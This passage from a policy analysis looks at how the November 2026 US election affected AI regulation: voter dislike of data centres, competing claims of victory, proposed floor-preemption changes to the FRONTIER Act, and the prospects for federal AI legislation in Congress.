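The evidence suggests that voters who disliked data centres and distrusted technology companies helped some Democrats win in November, and made it safer for politicians to support regulation. There is much less evidence that many people voted for measures against catastrophic risk. When Brad Carson, who helps to run Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", he was crediting his own cause with a victory that was due in large part to other factors.

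After the election, the regulators' side turned the charge of being out of touch against the industry. Before the vote, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen had already told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Afterwards, even the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China", the administration's favourite argument, "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". In 2025 the White House had used the charge as a reason for officials to discount safety advocates. In late 2026 the industry's opponents used it to explain a result they already had, though it explains an election no better than it refuted safety research.

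### The FRONTIER Act after the election

The election seems to have had a clearer effect on the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace its ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. She probably had more freedom to do this because her party was about to control the House, and there is no sign that either of them had learned anything new about AI's users.

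A federal law that set only minimum standards would please EPIC, whose director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. It would give businesses much less of the uniformity Schruers says they need, because they would still have to follow California's law wherever it went further than the federal one.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. But Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, and Trump could still veto it. At the December conference, Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Fiefia plans to bring his own bill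 back to the Utah legislature in the coming session.
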